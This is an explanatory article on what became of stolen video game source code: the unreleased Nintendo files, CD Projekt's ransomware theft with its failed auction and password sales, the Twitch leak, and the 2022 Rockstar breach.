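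The July release is usually reported as about 3 gigabytes. Some accounts give the same figure for the May files, so sources may have confused the two releases. If both sizes are right, the two best-known batches make up roughly a quarter of one percent of the rumoured total. Later batches added more, but there is no reliable figure for the combined size.

The size of the missing data is a poor guide to its contents, though. Source code is text and takes up little space, while finished builds, artwork and video take up far more. The missing terabytes might contain dozens of unseen games, or mostly duplicates of games anyone could buy.

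In October 2020, RGDWiki listed material that had not appeared, including the source code of the original Japanese *Pokémon Red* and *Green* and of most Pokémon games released between 2009 and 2014. The list also included the Switch's start-up code, which became public two months later. VGC mentioned trade-fair demos of Nintendo 64 games that people had expected to find in the collection but hadn't. Some of the missing Pokémon material may have come out since, because a different thief stole from Game Freak, the studio behind the series, in 2024.

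There is no public inventory of what Clark copied, so he may never have had the files that fans tend to call "not leaked", a label that implies somebody still has them. If he did have them, either they are still in restricted circulation or the last person who held them has deleted them.

### Why people who wanted the files refused to use them

An emulator is a program that imitates a console on another machine. The developers of Dolphin, which imitates the GameCube and the Wii, said that using any of the leaked code would mean the immediate end of the project. Emulator makers can usually defend their work if they figured out a console's behaviour by testing it, but programmers who had read Nintendo's code would find it much harder to show that they hadn't copied any of it.

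The suspicion grew when a PC version of *Super Mario 64* happened to begin circulating in the same week as the Wii files. VGC could not tell whether the leak had influenced it. Fans had reconstructed the game's code from the cartridge the year before, so they did not need stolen code.

Preservationists were mostly silent. The Video Game History Foundation declined to comment to Vice. The Internet Archive briefly hosted some of the files, then removed them, though one of its directors, Mark Graham, knew of no request from Nintendo. A developer who specialises in game history, speaking anonymously to avoid upsetting Nintendo, said the company had turned out to be much better than most at keeping its old work. The developer also thought nobody should encourage theft on this scale.

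Some of the objections were unrelated to copyright. The July files included private e-mails from Argonaut, some of them about pornography passed around the office. VGDensetsu points out that this exposed cases of harassment that the victims had not chosen to raise. Cuthbert disliked strangers on Twitter asking him to explain every offhand comment in decades-old code, and called it insulting at worst, though he still discussed the parts that fascinated him.

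VGDensetsu also argues that preserving a game doesn't require putting it online. The Game Preservation Society in Japan, for example, stores rare games without distributing them, which annoys people who want copies. But historians can't study material that companies keep to themselves. Jeremy Parish, a former games journalist, called the leak "awful" but wished publishers would work with archivists so that leaks would matter less.

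Glitch City Laboratories suffered the most for its connection to the leak. Its members had spent years reverse-engineering Pokémon games, and now anyone could accuse them of having read the leaked source code. The administrators restored the site's encyclopedia to a version from before the leak and closed the site on 1 September 2020.

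## Was CD Projekt's stolen code sold, and did that keep it private?

The thieves who broke into CD Projekt in February 2021 put its code up for auction when the company refused to pay them. Almost immediately, they announced that they had accepted a private offer on condition that the code not be distributed further. A month later, they were offering passwords to the same code for $10,000 each. The sale probably never went through, and if it did, the buyer got very little for the money.

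### The ransom note

CD Projekt discovered the attack on Monday 8 February and announced it on Twitter the next day. Two months earlier, the company had released *Cyberpunk 2077* with so many faults that it offered refunds, the PlayStation Store stopped selling the game, and investors sued.

The company published the ransom note with its announcement. In the passages International Business Times quoted, the thieves said they had taken full copies of the source code for *Cyberpunk 2077*, *The Witcher 3*, *Gwent* and an unreleased version of *The Witcher 3* from the company's Perforce server, which stores code and its history. They also claimed to have accounting, legal and personnel documents. They gave CD Projekt 48 hours to contact them, and threatened otherwise to sell or leak the code and send the documents to "our contacts in gaming journalism". They also said the share price would fall,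 and it fell 6% on the news.

VULKK's *CD Projekt got epically hacked and blackmailed* (2021) reproduces the company's reply: "We will not give in to the demands nor negotiate with the actor." CD Projekt acknowledged that its refusal might lead to the release of the data. It said that the attackers had encrypted some of its devices, but that its backups were intact and it had begun restoring from them. Meyer (2021), writing in Fortune, described this as answering extortion with openness. Because CD Projekt had published the note, the attackers could no longer threaten to reveal the break-in, but they still had the files.

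### Why backups were not enough

When ransomware only encrypts files, the attacker charges the victim for the key to unlock them. A company with good backups can wipe its machines, restore its data and ignore the demand. A company that pays can check whether the key works by trying to open the files.

Backups don't help against data extortion, where thieves threaten to release or sell stolen files, because the thieves still have a copy. Paying them is also a worse deal than paying for a decryption key, since no test can show that they have deleted every copy. Input's *Cyberpunk 2077 source code reportedly sold by hackers* gives this as one reason security experts usually advise against paying.

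CD Projekt's attackers both encrypted the company's data and stole copies of it, a combination that Kaspersky's *Cyberpunk 2021* called common in recent years. Their leverage was the stolen copies, as they don't seem to have expected much from the encryption. In their note, quoted by Threatpost, they wrote that they understood the company could most likely recover from backups.

Some gangs dropped encryption altogether. At the end of April 2021, one called Babuk announced that it would only steal data and threaten to publish it. It also invited groups without a website to use its own, according to *Babuk re-organizes as Payload Bin, offers its first leak* (Dissent, 2021). CD Projekt's code was the first thing to appear on the site.

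The security company Emsisoft attributed the CD Projekt attack to HelloKitty, a ransomware gang that had started only the previous November. SentinelOne noted in *HelloKitty ransomware lacks stealth but still strikes home* that the gang did not appear to be leaking victims' data at the time. CD Projekt and potential buyers therefore had little evidence of whether the gang kept its promises.

### *Gwent* goes first

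The thieves gave away the code of *Gwent*, a free card game set in the world of *The Witcher*, before they tried to sell the rest. Ehrhardt (2021), in *Hacked Witcher 3, Cyberpunk 2077 Source Code Allegedly Sold*, reported that they had apparently posted all of the *Gwent* code on a hacking forum after CD Projekt refused to negotiate. Vice confirmed that the code was authentic. According to Input, the leak was probably meant to prove that the hack was real and to attract bidders, which seems right. The thieves gave up little by leaking it, since they still had the code for the games people were likely to pay for.

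CD Projekt sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law that lets copyright holders ask websites to remove infringing material. GameSpot's *CD Projekt Uses DMCA Takedowns To Slow Spread Of Stolen Code* (2021) says that two Twitter users received notices on 18 February for sharing the *Gwent* code. DSOGaming's *CD Projekt Red uses DMCA to shut down Twitter accounts* reproduces the wording, which describes the material as "Illegally obtained source code of Gwent: The Witcher Card Game." By claiming the code as its own, the company effectively confirmed that the leak was genuine.

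The notices removed tweets, but the code remained on torrent sites. If the thieves copied the *Gwent* code shortly before CD Projekt noticed them, it became public within days of the theft.

### An auction that lasted a few hours

On Wednesday 10 February vx-underground, a Twitter account and website that collects malware, reported that the rest of the code was going up for auction on Exploit, a Russian-language criminal forum. The seller used the name "redengine", after the software CD Projekt uses to build its games. The lot included the code of *Cyberpunk 2077*, *The Witcher 3*, an unreleased version of that game with ray tracing (a more realistic way of drawing light), and *Thronebreaker*, a story-based game that grew out of *Gwent*. The seller also promised internal documents and evidence of unspecified "offenses" by the company.

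According to Batchelor's *Hackers claim to have sold Cyberpunk 2077, Witcher 3 source code*, bidding was to start at $1 million and rise in steps of $500,000, or a buyer could end the auction at once by paying $7 million. Buyers had to deposit 0.1 bitcoin before bidding. Threatpost valued the deposit at about $44,900, but that was roughly the price of a whole bitcoin, so the deposit was worth closer to $4,500.

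Austin Merritt, an analyst at the security company Digital Shadows, looked at the forum thread for Threatpost before the auction began and found six replies. Most questioned whether the offer was genuine, because redengine had no reputation on the forum. Nobody had yet shown any interest in buying.

Reports disagree about when bidding opened. PCGamesInsider.biz's *CD Projekt hackers put Cyberpunk 2077 and Witcher 3 source code up* gives 1 p.m. Moscow time on Wednesday. Merritt, who had read the post, gave the same hour on Thursday and is more likely to be right. According to Kotaku Australia, the Israeli threat-intelligence company KELA reported that the auction had ended early on Friday morning, Australian time, when it was still Thursday in Moscow. If Merritt's date is right, the code was on sale for less than a day, and perhaps only for an afternoon.

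The seller had posted a short explanation that begins, in the translation Batchelor quotes, "An offer was received outside the forum that satisfied us." It says the seller had to withdraw the lot because the offer came with a condition of no further distribution. The clumsy English leaves unclear whom the condition bound, but it must have applied at least to the seller, since a promise by the buyer not to pass the code on would not have forced the seller to withdraw anything.

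### Did anybody buy it?

KELA believed that the auction was genuine and that the seller had the data, according to Computing's *Cyberpunk 2077 and Witcher 3 source code reportedly sold*. Statt gave KELA's reasons in *Cyberpunk and Witcher hackers auction off stolen source code*, a report for The Verge. The seller required a deposit and was willing to use a guarantor, a trusted forum member who holds the buyer's money until the goods have changed hands. A KELA analyst had also downloaded a sample.

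All of this shows that the seller probably had the code and was prepared to sell it, but not that anyone paid. The deposit and the guarantor were safeguards for a sale on the forum, and the seller said the offer had come from outside it. The only evidence of the sale that KELA made public was the seller's post.

vx-underground seemed to have more. It first wrote that "Rumors suggest that the auction was a success", adding that it could not provide screenshots and didn't know the price. It then posted an update saying that it had confirmed the auction was closed and that "Someone has indeed purchased the material." The image that came with this, which it credited to another Twitter user, was a screenshot of one of the hackers saying that the auction was over. If vx-underground had any other evidence, it did not publish it.

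News coverage soon dropped the hedges. Computing quoted the first of those messages without the words "Rumors suggest that", which presented a rumour as fact. The Verge reported in its headline that the hackers auctioned off the code, though the seller said the auction had produced no winner. Borys titled an article *Stolen Source Code of Cyberpunk 2077 and The Witcher 3 Sold*, but wrote in it only that the auction had "probably concluded with a deal". A month later, in *CD Projekt Red Game Data to be Sold in 'Charity' Auction*, Behr (2021) reported more accurately that the data had not sold at the auction and that rumours suggested it had sold elsewhere.

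Nobody has publicly identified a buyer, a price or a payment. There is no evidence for the most popular guess in February 2021, that CD Projekt had quietly bought back its own code. Ehrhardt and Input both raised the idea. The company would have wanted a ban on further distribution and could have afforded the opening price, but it had said publicly two days earlier that it would not negotiate. Buying the code would also have been foolish because, as an anonymous commenter on the hardware site TechPowerUp pointed out, a seller with several backups could take the company's money and sell the code again.

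The same commenter thought it more likely that the hacker had invented the sale to save face. Others on the site agreed, and one wrote that there was "no evidence anyone actually bought it". These were anonymous commenters under a news story with no inside knowledge, but their explanation fits what Merritt saw. A newcomer had asked a doubtful audience for at least a million dollars and attracted no visible interest. Announcing a private sale would have let him leave before everyone saw that there were no bids. It would also have made the gang look successful to its next victim.

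The seller's post also mentions only an offer, not a payment. Someone may have made the offer, perhaps as a joke or to see more of the files, and then failed to pay. In that case, the seller would have been telling the truth on Thursday and would still have had the code to sell the following week.

In March the gang asked $10,000 for each password, one hundredth of the opening bid, which is strong evidence against a completed sale. If it had just made a million dollars or more from the code, it would have had little reason to go back for such small sums, or to advertise that it had cheated a customer who could afford to spend that much. The gang may still have had a real buyer and cheated them anyway.

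### Ten thousand dollars a password

ITPro's *Hackers auction stolen CD Projekt data with 'charity fundraiser'* describes the March offer, which Brett Callow, an analyst at Emsisoft, found on a dark-web site that probably belonged to HelloKitty. The gang called it "charity fundraising" and promised donors archive passwords that would open the code and assets of games including *The Witcher 3* and *Cyberpunk 2077*. It said company reports would go to the media, not the general public.

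The offer's torrent file was dated 13 March, thirty days after the supposed sale. If the gang had promised a buyer not to distribute the code, it kept that promise for a month at most.

CD Projekt had restored its files from backups without needing a key from the gang. After the stolen code failed to sell, the gang put it in a torrent as locked archives and tried to sell the passwords. Anyone could download and share the files, so the gang did not need to host hundreds of gigabytes or send them to buyers. It only had to keep a few passwords secret. Once a password got out, anyone with a copy of that archive could open it.

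Locked archives do not count as publicly posted code, since a person who downloads one can't read the files inside. The format used here does leave file names visible unless the person packing the files chooses otherwise, and *Notes:Cyberpunk 2077*, a page on The Cutting Room Floor, a wiki about unused game content, counts 861,255 files and folders in the *Cyberpunk 2077* archive. The gang also left some files unlocked, and these were the next material after *Gwent* that anyone could open. They were mainly development kits belonging to Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo, which the gang had not attacked and which supply the kits to studios that make games for their consoles. Video Games Chronicle's *Stolen CD Projekt data including Cyberpunk's source code has reportedly leaked* says that the gang left these files unlocked to prove that its offer was genuine.

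On 31 May Babuk's site, by then renamed Payload Bin, listed CD Projekt as its first leak and promised to make all the source code available. Dissent, who runs the site DataBreaches.net, asked, "So what, exactly, happened to that sale with 'no further distribution?'" Payload Bin did not explain how it had got the files. It may have got them from HelloKitty, since Babuk had been looking for gangs that needed somewhere to publish, or it may have downloaded the public torrent.

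### What CD Projekt could confirm

On 10 June, CD Projekt said in its *Security breach update* that it now had reason to believe stolen internal data was circulating on the internet. It could not yet confirm the exact contents, but believed they might include details of current and former employees and contractors as well as material related to its games. It warned that someone might have altered the data since the theft. The company had contacted Interpol and Europol, was working with the Polish police, and threatened action against people who shared the data.

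The mention of employees weakened the company's assurance to former staff in February that it had no evidence of anyone accessing their personal data. PC Gamer's *CD Projekt confirms stolen source code is being circulated online* (2021) called it disappointing that, after four months, CD Projekt still couldn't say what the thieves had taken or whom it affected. The company released the update during the livestream that opened Summer Game Fest, a major showcase for new games, and readers on Twitter assumed it hoped nobody would notice.

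By then, according to Behr, the attack had already delayed a patch for *Cyberpunk 2077* and pushed the company's annual results from 30 March to 19 April. Both delays came before the main code circulated widely, so the break-in and the encryption caused them. The 10 June statement gives no figure for the harm caused by the leak itself.

It is less clear whether the code was readable at that point. PC Gamer, relying on DataBreaches.net, reported that people either had cracked the passwords or were sharing them freely, and that anyone who wanted access could seemingly get it. DSOGaming reported in June that the code of all the games was on torrent sites. But in April 2024 it said that the archives had been locked all along and that most people who had them could not open them.

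These reports can all be true if a few people had working passwords or already unlocked copies, while most downloaders had neither. The Cutting Room Floor mentions an unencrypted copy of the *Cyberpunk 2077* code but doesn't say when it appeared. People could have shared such a copy for years without it becoming easy to find. So in June 2021 the code was circulating at least among a limited group, and the *Cyberpunk 2077* code may have been fully public.

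### The passwords of April 2024

Nearly three years later, a person using the names Gookee and kapuchin0 announced that HelloKitty was now called HelloGookie. Toulas, reporting for BleepingComputer on 19 April 2024, wrote that this person claimed to have created the original ransomware and released old material on a new dark-web site to mark the change. The material included data stolen from the network company Cisco, four keys that might let some earlier victims recover their files, and passwords to CD Projekt's code.

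DSOGaming's *The Witcher 3 Next-Gen leaked source code fully unlocked* confirmed that the passwords worked and that they opened both versions of *The Witcher 3*, *Gwent* and *Thronebreaker*. Working passwords are better evidence of a close link between Gookee and the original thieves than a name is, but they are not conclusive if other people had been sharing them since 2021. The inclusion of *Gwent* is odd because its code had been freely available since the first week, though the later archive may have held a fuller copy.

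The *Cyberpunk 2077* code stayed locked. heise online's *Ransomware* reported that the gang was still asking for donations and had apparently not yet raised the $40,000 it wanted before it would release the password. This was more than three years after CD Projekt's refusal, and the sum was a twenty-fifth of the opening bid the gang had once asked for everything.

Several reports added that people had already compiled *The Witcher 3* from the code, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. Toulas first reports the claim, citing a post by vx-underground, but then gives a different account from a member of the group known as sventek. In that account, the stolen files included a developer build that people could run, and the group was "now working on compiling the game from the source". The group supplied a video and screenshots, which it said came from an early build. Running a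 build that CD Projekt had compiled in or before 2021 shows that the files are real, but not that outsiders can compile the game themselves, which would need a working set of the studio's tools and settings.

The group may well have managed it later, since it had the code, the assets and some logs from earlier builds. Sventek also said that the group had already compiled *Cyberpunk 2077* and that it was behind the leak of the GTA V code. Sventek seems to be the only source for the first claim, but if it is true, at least one group could read the *Cyberpunk 2077* code while the gang was still charging for it.

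The reported sizes don't match either. Heise online describes a 750 GB download of compressed files, while sventek told Toulas that the data was 450 GB uncompressed. Unpacking an archive does not make it smaller, so the two figures presumably refer to different collections.

The table gives the earliest date at which each part was open to anyone, as far as the reports allow.

| Material | What the thieves did with it | Open to anyone |
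|---|---|---|
| *Gwent* | Posted it free to advertise the auction | February 2021 |
| Console development kits | Left them unlocked in the torrent | By June 2021 |
| *The Witcher 3* (both versions) and *Thronebreaker* | Auctioned them, then sold passwords | April 2024 at the latest |
| *Cyberpunk 2077* | Auctioned it, then sold passwords | Possibly June 2021; the gang's own archive was still locked in April 2024 |

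The lag for *The Witcher 3* was therefore at most about 38 months, or about four months if the June 2021 reports of shared passwords were right.

DSOGaming did not expect much to come of the release. CD Projekt was about to publish its own modding tools for *The Witcher 3*, which would be far more useful to most modders than the source code. The site thought that small developers might learn from how the studio had written its scripts and drawn its worlds, though they could not legally use any of the code.

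### A promise nobody could enforce

Even a completed sale would not have guaranteed that the code stayed private, because the buyer could not have sued the gang for breaking a promise. Every member with access to the files, including anyone who left, would also have had to keep them private. Gookee seems unlikely to have done so, since according to Toulas he leaked the source code of HelloKitty's own ransomware on a hacking forum in October 2023.

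CD Projekt's stolen code was probably never sold, and a sale would not have reliably kept it private. Most people could not read *The Witcher 3*'s code for up to three years because the gang failed to find customers. As long as the gang hoped that someone would pay, it had a reason to keep the passwords to itself. In February 2021, Fabian Wosar, Emsisoft's chief technology officer, predicted that the data would "most likely be leaked". It was, except possibly the code for *Cyberpunk 2077*.

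The gang does not seem to have finished the job. The *Hellogookie* page on Ransomware.live, a site that tracks such groups, records no activity under that name after 19 April 2024. In 2025, Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported that Kraken, a new Russian-speaking gang that had emerged from the remnants of HelloKitty, was encrypting its victims' files and threatening to publish them.

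## Why was Twitch's code given away at once?

Eight months after CD Projekt's attackers tried to auction its code, an anonymous 4chan user gave away Twitch's source code and, as far as anyone knows, never asked for money. In the post, the user mocked Amazon, which owns Twitch, called the platform's community toxic, and said the leak would encourage competition. The user's identity is still unknown, as is whether these were their real reasons for the leak.

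### From Monday to Wednesday

The post went up on Wednesday 6 October 2021 with a link to a 125 GB torrent. The first news report, VGC's *The entirety of Twitch has reportedly been leaked*, confirmed that anyone could download the files, though VGC did not download all of them. A source at Twitch told VGC that the material was genuine and that the company believed someone had taken it as recently as Monday. The Verge, in a report excerpted in APH Networks' *Twitch source code and creator payouts part of massive leak*, also confirmed the leak and found code from that week.

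If the source was right, Twitch's code was released about two days after it was stolen, compared with thirteen days for *Half-Life 2*. But the thief may have had access for longer and made a last copy on Monday, because the recent files only show when the copying ended.

The payment records were easy to check. Platformer's *A catastrophe at Twitch* reported that Vice found the figures for its own Twitch channel accurate. PC Gamer's *Massive Twitch data breach sees hackers release source code* noted that several streamers also confirmed theirs, and that most of them were joking about it.

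The unreleased game store in the files was codenamed Vapor. According to a Twitter user who had looked through the files, it seemed to combine many of Twitch's features with special support for popular games such as *Fortnite*. The Record thought the most sensitive folders were those on how Twitch verifies users' identities, along with the security team's studies of how someone might attack the company.

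### A configuration error

Twitch confirmed the breach within hours. That night, Twitch (2021) said that an error in a server configuration change had exposed some data to the internet, and that "a malicious third party" had then accessed it. On 15 October it added that the files were mainly documents from its source code repository, with some creators' payment data, and that the leak affected only a small fraction of users. Twitch didn't say in these statements when the exposure began.

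The same Twitter user had claimed that the torrent contained encrypted passwords, and PC Gamer repeated the claim and advised users to change their passwords. Twitch at first said only that it had no indication that login details had been exposed. By 15 October, it said that the leak had not exposed passwords and that it was confident nobody had accessed the systems that store login details, which it scrambles with bcrypt. It also said the intruder had not reached full card numbers or bank details. As a precaution, Twitch reset every stream key, the code that lets a streamer's software broadcast to a channel.

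A configuration error explains how an outsider could reach the data, but not why so much of it was exposed. Former Twitch engineers told Platformer that any engineer could copy every repository, and that the company had no effective defence against a dishonest employee. One of them still had a staff badge on their account more than a year after leaving. An intruder with an ordinary engineer's access could therefore have copied all the code. An employee could have done the same, although Twitch's reference to a third party suggests that it didn't suspect one.

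Turkey's data protection authority counted 35,274 affected people in that country alone. It concluded that Twitch should have taken certain security measures before the breach but took them only afterward. The authority fined Twitch 2 million lira (about $58,000), an eighth of it for failing to report the breach, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye fines Twitch 2 mln liras over data leak*.

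### "FOR FREE"

The post called Twitch's community "a disgusting toxic cesspool" and said the leak was meant to "foster more disruption and competition" in video streaming. The Record took this as a response to hate raids, in which bots flood a streamer's chat with abuse. Thousands of streamers had stopped broadcasting for a day that September because they thought Twitch was doing too little about the raids. The lines news sites quoted don't mention hate raids, but CyberScoop's *Trolls defaced Twitch’s website with pictures of Jeff Bezos* reported that the post also referred to #DoBetterTwitch, one of the protesters' hashtags.

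The torrent exposed what streamers earned, and according to CyberScoop some of them feared that people would use this to harass them. The post presented the earnings as entertainment, inviting readers to find out how much their favourite streamer was "really making". This seems at odds with a wish to help streamers. Platformer's writer, who rarely trusts anonymous hackers' accounts of their motives, still thought that Twitch's record on abuse might have had something to do with the attack.

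Another line reads more like a boast: "Jeff Bezos paid $970 million for this. We're giving it away FOR FREE." Amazon, Bezos's company, paid that price for Twitch in 2014. The poster may have mainly wanted to humiliate a very rich company and used the protest as an excuse, or may have been sincerely angry and also enjoyed the joke. The "we" could be one person. The Record at first named the hacker collective Anonymous as the source, then removed the claim.

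Thieves with this much data usually publish a sample and put the rest up for sale, as Trend Micro's *Twitch Confirms Huge Data Leak* (2021) pointed out, but the poster gave Twitch's code away. Two days after the post, CyberScoop reported no indication that anyone had used the files to extort Twitch or its users. There was time for a demand and a refusal between Monday and Wednesday, since CD Projekt's attackers had given that company 48 hours, but nobody has reported either. A private sale before the posting is harder to rule out.

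The thief also gave up the chance to use the code quietly. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding passwords left in code, searched the repositories and found nearly 6,600 passwords and digital keys that give access to other services. They included 194 keys for Amazon's cloud computing service and four for the payment company Stripe. GitGuardian did not test any of them, to avoid confusing the investigators, so the number that worked is unknown. A thief who wanted money could have tried the passwords and keys before Twitch knew about the breach, but once the code was public, Twitch knew which ones to replace.

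GitGuardian argued that the poster had probably done Twitch a favour, because other people had probably found the same open server and said nothing. GitGuardian offered no evidence that anyone else had found the server.

### Was there a part two?

The poster described the source code as "part one" and, according to VGC, did not say what would follow. No second part is known to have appeared. Three years later, Turkish Minute's *Turkey fines Twitch 2 million lira for data breach* (2024) still described a leak of 125 GB. This is weak evidence that there was no second part, because the Turkish authority was investigating the first release. But a second release of any size would have been hard to miss, because Twitch is so well known.

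The reported size of 125 GB and Vice's measurement of 135 GB probably describe the same torrent. Some computers count a gigabyte as about 1.07 billion bytes instead of 1 billion, and 125 of those larger gigabytes make about 134 billion bytes. GitGuardian's figure of 200 GB is for the unzipped files.

According to the post, part one contained all of Twitch's code, so a second part would presumably have contained something else. Trend Micro warned that it might be passwords and other user data. If Twitch was right about its login systems, the thief had no passwords to release. The thief may have kept internal messages or more payment records, or may have had nothing left and wanted to keep people watching. Any remaining data counts as withheld, but the only evidence that it exists is the phrase "part one" in an anonymous post.

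### What streamers earned

Somebody turned the payment records into a searchable leaderboard almost immediately. It showed that Twitch had paid 81 streamers more than $1 million each since August 2019. The top earner, a group of voice actors called Critical Role who play *Dungeons & Dragons* on camera, had received $9.6 million. *Amazon’s Twitch suffers massive data leak* (Morris, 2021) reported that the top ten had received more than $50 million in total, not counting sponsorships, merchandise or direct donations. By the next day, Vanian (2021) was focusing on the streamers' earnings in *Twitch data leak shows top game streamers earn big money*.

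The records were also useful for research. Earlier studies of how streamers make money had relied mainly on interviews and surveys. Houssard, Pilati and colleagues (2023), in *Monetization in online streaming platforms*, analysed the leaked revenues of the 10,000 highest-paid streamers, and could match 9,523 of them to current accounts. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and 1 if one person earns everything. It was 0.57 among the top 10,000 and, by extrapolation, an estimated 0.93 among all 9.2 million streamers on the platform. Bigger streamers earned less for each hour people spent watching them.

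The researchers didn't need the torrent because they took the figures from lists that journalists and analysts had already published. A list of names and sums is easy to copy and understand, whereas 6,000 repositories are useful mainly to programmers with time to study them. In 2024, Horetski's *Turkey fines Twitch over data breach that revealed top streamer income* still recalled the leak for the earnings and for an alleged list of streamers whom Twitch's staff were not to ban.

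### Jeff Bezos's face

The closest thing to a public attack came two days after the leak, early on Friday 8 October, when a close-up of Bezos replaced the background pictures on Twitch's pages for GTA V, *Minecraft* and several other games. Kotaku noticed that the same image had appeared in the 4chan post. Whoever changed the backgrounds had probably seen that post, but so had many other people.

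In *Hackers deface Twitch with pictures of Jeff Bezos, following massive data breach* (2021), TechSpot thought the most likely culprits were people who had the leaked code. The Verge's report, excerpted in APH Networks' *Twitch defaced with pictures of Jeff Bezos*, said the code might have shown people how to change the images, but the cause could also have been cache poisoning, which means tricking a website into storing a false copy of a file and showing it to visitors. Kotaku called the cause a mystery. Even if the code did help, the result was a prank, and most of the pictures were gone within hours.

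Sergey Shcherbel, a security expert at Kaspersky, told CyberScoop that the leaked code and details of Twitch's infrastructure would make it easier to find other weaknesses. No serious attack is known to have followed, though outsiders might not have noticed an intruder who quietly used one of the keys. Twitch could replace its keys and fix its servers, which would have made the leaked code less useful to an attacker over time.

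### Was Kick built on the stolen code?

The poster had promised competition, and in December 2022 a competitor called Kick attracted attention with a site that looked much like Twitch. Some users soon alleged that Kick had used the stolen code. PopTopic's *KICK.COM 404* cited a screenshot showing the Twitch logo in Kick's video player and suggested that the screenshot, if authentic, was proof. PopTopic is not a careful source, because its article lightly rewords a passage from GitGuardian's analysis and even keeps the statement that "we" had searched the repositories.

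The logo came from Twitch's own player, which Kick had embedded in its page. The streamer Hasan Piker clicked on one such video and found an ordinary Twitch broadcast, according to Dexerto's *Hasan baffled after finding Twitch streams embedded on Trainwreck’s Kick site*. Embedding the player this way broke Twitch's rules but didn't require stolen code. Sportskeeda reported that a developer known as Ottomated, who examined Kick's code for the streamer Ludwig, found it similar to Twitch's but not a direct copy. Ottomated could presumably see only the code that Kick sends to viewers' browsers, so this finding doesn't rule out stolen code on Kick's servers.

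Kick had little need to steal Twitch's live streaming technology, the hardest part to build, because it could rent similar technology from Amazon, Twitch's parent company. Amazon had offered this service since July 2020, more than a year before the leak, and AWS's *How Twitch built the global live streaming network that powers Amazon IVS* traces it to the same origin as Twitch's own system. Kick uses Amazon's cloud for its streaming and hosting, according to Gameland, so it was paying Amazon for much of what the poster had released for free.

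Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, later said in an interview that Kick had "downright copied the site". Norton's *Twitch CEO blasts Kick & YouTube for ‘copying’ their formula* reports that he also accused YouTube and Facebook of remaking Twitch under their own names, so he was probably talking about the design and not the leaked files.

Rivals mostly lacked viewers and streamers, which a copy of the code did not provide. The Conversation argued after the leak that Twitch had a strong advantage over newcomers because streaming culture was so closely tied to it. Kick, which belonged to an online casino, tried to attract streamers by offering them 95% of subscription revenue, and Sternlicht (2023) reported that many were leaving Twitch after it cut their share. Twitch still had 61.1% of the market when Clancy complained about being copied.

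## What happened to the code taken from Rockstar in 2022?

Arion Kurtaj, a British teenager, broke into Rockstar Games in September 2022. He released footage of the unfinished GTA VI almost at once and tried to sell the GTA V code, but said the GTA VI code was not for sale. Several people traded the GTA V code in private before at least some of it, and perhaps all, became public fifteen months after the break-in. No full copy of the GTA VI code has appeared, and Kurtaj may never have had one.

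### A message to the whole company

Kurtaj belonged to Lapsus$, a loose group of online extortionists. In September 2022 he was 17 and on bail for earlier offences. *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ hacker sentenced to seven years* (Martin, 2026) reports that he was staying in a hotel for his protection because rival hackers had threatened him. The police had confiscated his computer, so he used a streaming stick plugged into the room's television to break into Uber, the digital bank Revolut and Rockstar.

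Arion Kurtaj reached Rockstar's internal wiki and its staff chat on Slack. HotHardware's *LAPSUS$ Teen Hackers Found Guilty Of Audaciously Leaking GTA 6 Footage* says he claimed on Slack to have downloaded all the GTA VI data and threatened to release it if Rockstar did not contact him. Insurance Journal's 2023 trial coverage reports that the message went to every employee and threatened the release of the source code. Inquisitr's *GTA VI hacker Arion Kurtaj gets seven years but is freed* (2026), relaying a BBC court report, adds that he gave the company 24 hours.

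Rockstar did not cooperate. Early on Sunday 18 September he posted 90 clips on GTAForums under the name TeaPotUberHacker. He wrote, "Its possible i could leak more data soon" (quoted in Dark Reading's *Rockstar Games Confirms 'Grand Theft Auto 6' Breach*), and listed what he might leak, which was the code and assets of both games and a test build of GTA VI. In another message that day, reproduced in Help Net Security's *GTA 6 in-development footage leaked* (2022), he said he was "looking to negotiate a deal" and asked Rockstar or its parent company, Take-Two, to contact him.

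Kurtaj had threatened to release code but posted mainly footage. CD Projekt's attackers had also started with a sample, the code of *Gwent*. According to Inquisitr, Rockstar said the footage revealed that one of the playable characters was a woman, which it had been saving for its marketing. It also said recovery cost $5 million and took thousands of hours of staff time.

Take-Two told investors that it expected no long-term effect on development. The leaked footage does not seem to have deterred many buyers. Xinhua's *GTA 6 hacker gets seven-year jail term* (2026) reports that GTA VI came out on 19 November 2026 and, by Take-Two's estimate, made $3.79 billion in retail sales on its first day.

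### One game for sale, the other not

In September 2022 the hacker was inviting offers above $10,000 for the code and assets of GTA V but was not selling the GTA VI code "at this time", according to a BleepingComputer report reproduced by Vumetric. Bitdefender's *Hacker posts GTA VI videos on GTAForums* and Security Affairs' *Alleged Grand Theft Auto 6 (GTA6) gameplay videos and source code leaked* say much the same but cite BleepingComputer, so the three count as one source. Help Net Security also described the GTA V offer, made on Telegram, and said the hacker had posted snippets of the code to show he had it.

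The hacker may have held back the GTA VI code because it was his best leverage over Rockstar, which would have had little reason to pay him once he had sold it to someone else. Or he may have had little of it to sell.

Accounts differ on whether the hacker posted any code at the start. Inquisitr, whose newsroom uses AI tools, says he put "the clips and source code" on the forum. According to the prosecution, as reported in Markovic's *GTA 6 hacker sentenced to seven years and released the same day* (2026), he posted the clips and only threatened to leak the code. Insider Gaming's *"Reasonable Degree of Certainty" That GTA 5 Source Code Was Stolen* reported that parts of the GTA V source files had come out with the footage, which could reconcile the two accounts. So a little of the GTA V code was public almost immediately, but it was too little to be of much use, and the fifteen-month lag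 before the later release is more informative.

### Fifteen months of private trading

The hacker's original account had apparently also sent files to people privately on the day of the leak. Insider Gaming found that these files contained more of the GTA V code than he had posted publicly. Soon afterwards, an account called 100ksource posted more unseen code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Insider Gaming thought this suggested that other people had copies, although the hacker could have opened that account himself.

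On 29 September, Parreno (2022), in *Rumor*, relayed claims from a private Telegram channel that Kurtaj had sold the GTA V code before his arrest and that the buyer was now offering it for resale. This is weak evidence, because people were using new accounts to claim to be the hacker almost every day, and Help Net Security had reported that a scammer already seemed to be exploiting the offer.

Later that year, part of GTA V's scripting code appeared on GitHub. A DMCA notice got it removed, but Henderson's *Parts of GTA 5 Source Code Leaks Online* cited a report that it was still fairly easy to find. Henderson did not know whether the code came from Kurtaj's theft. It may have been older material, since some GTA code had leaked about seven years earlier.

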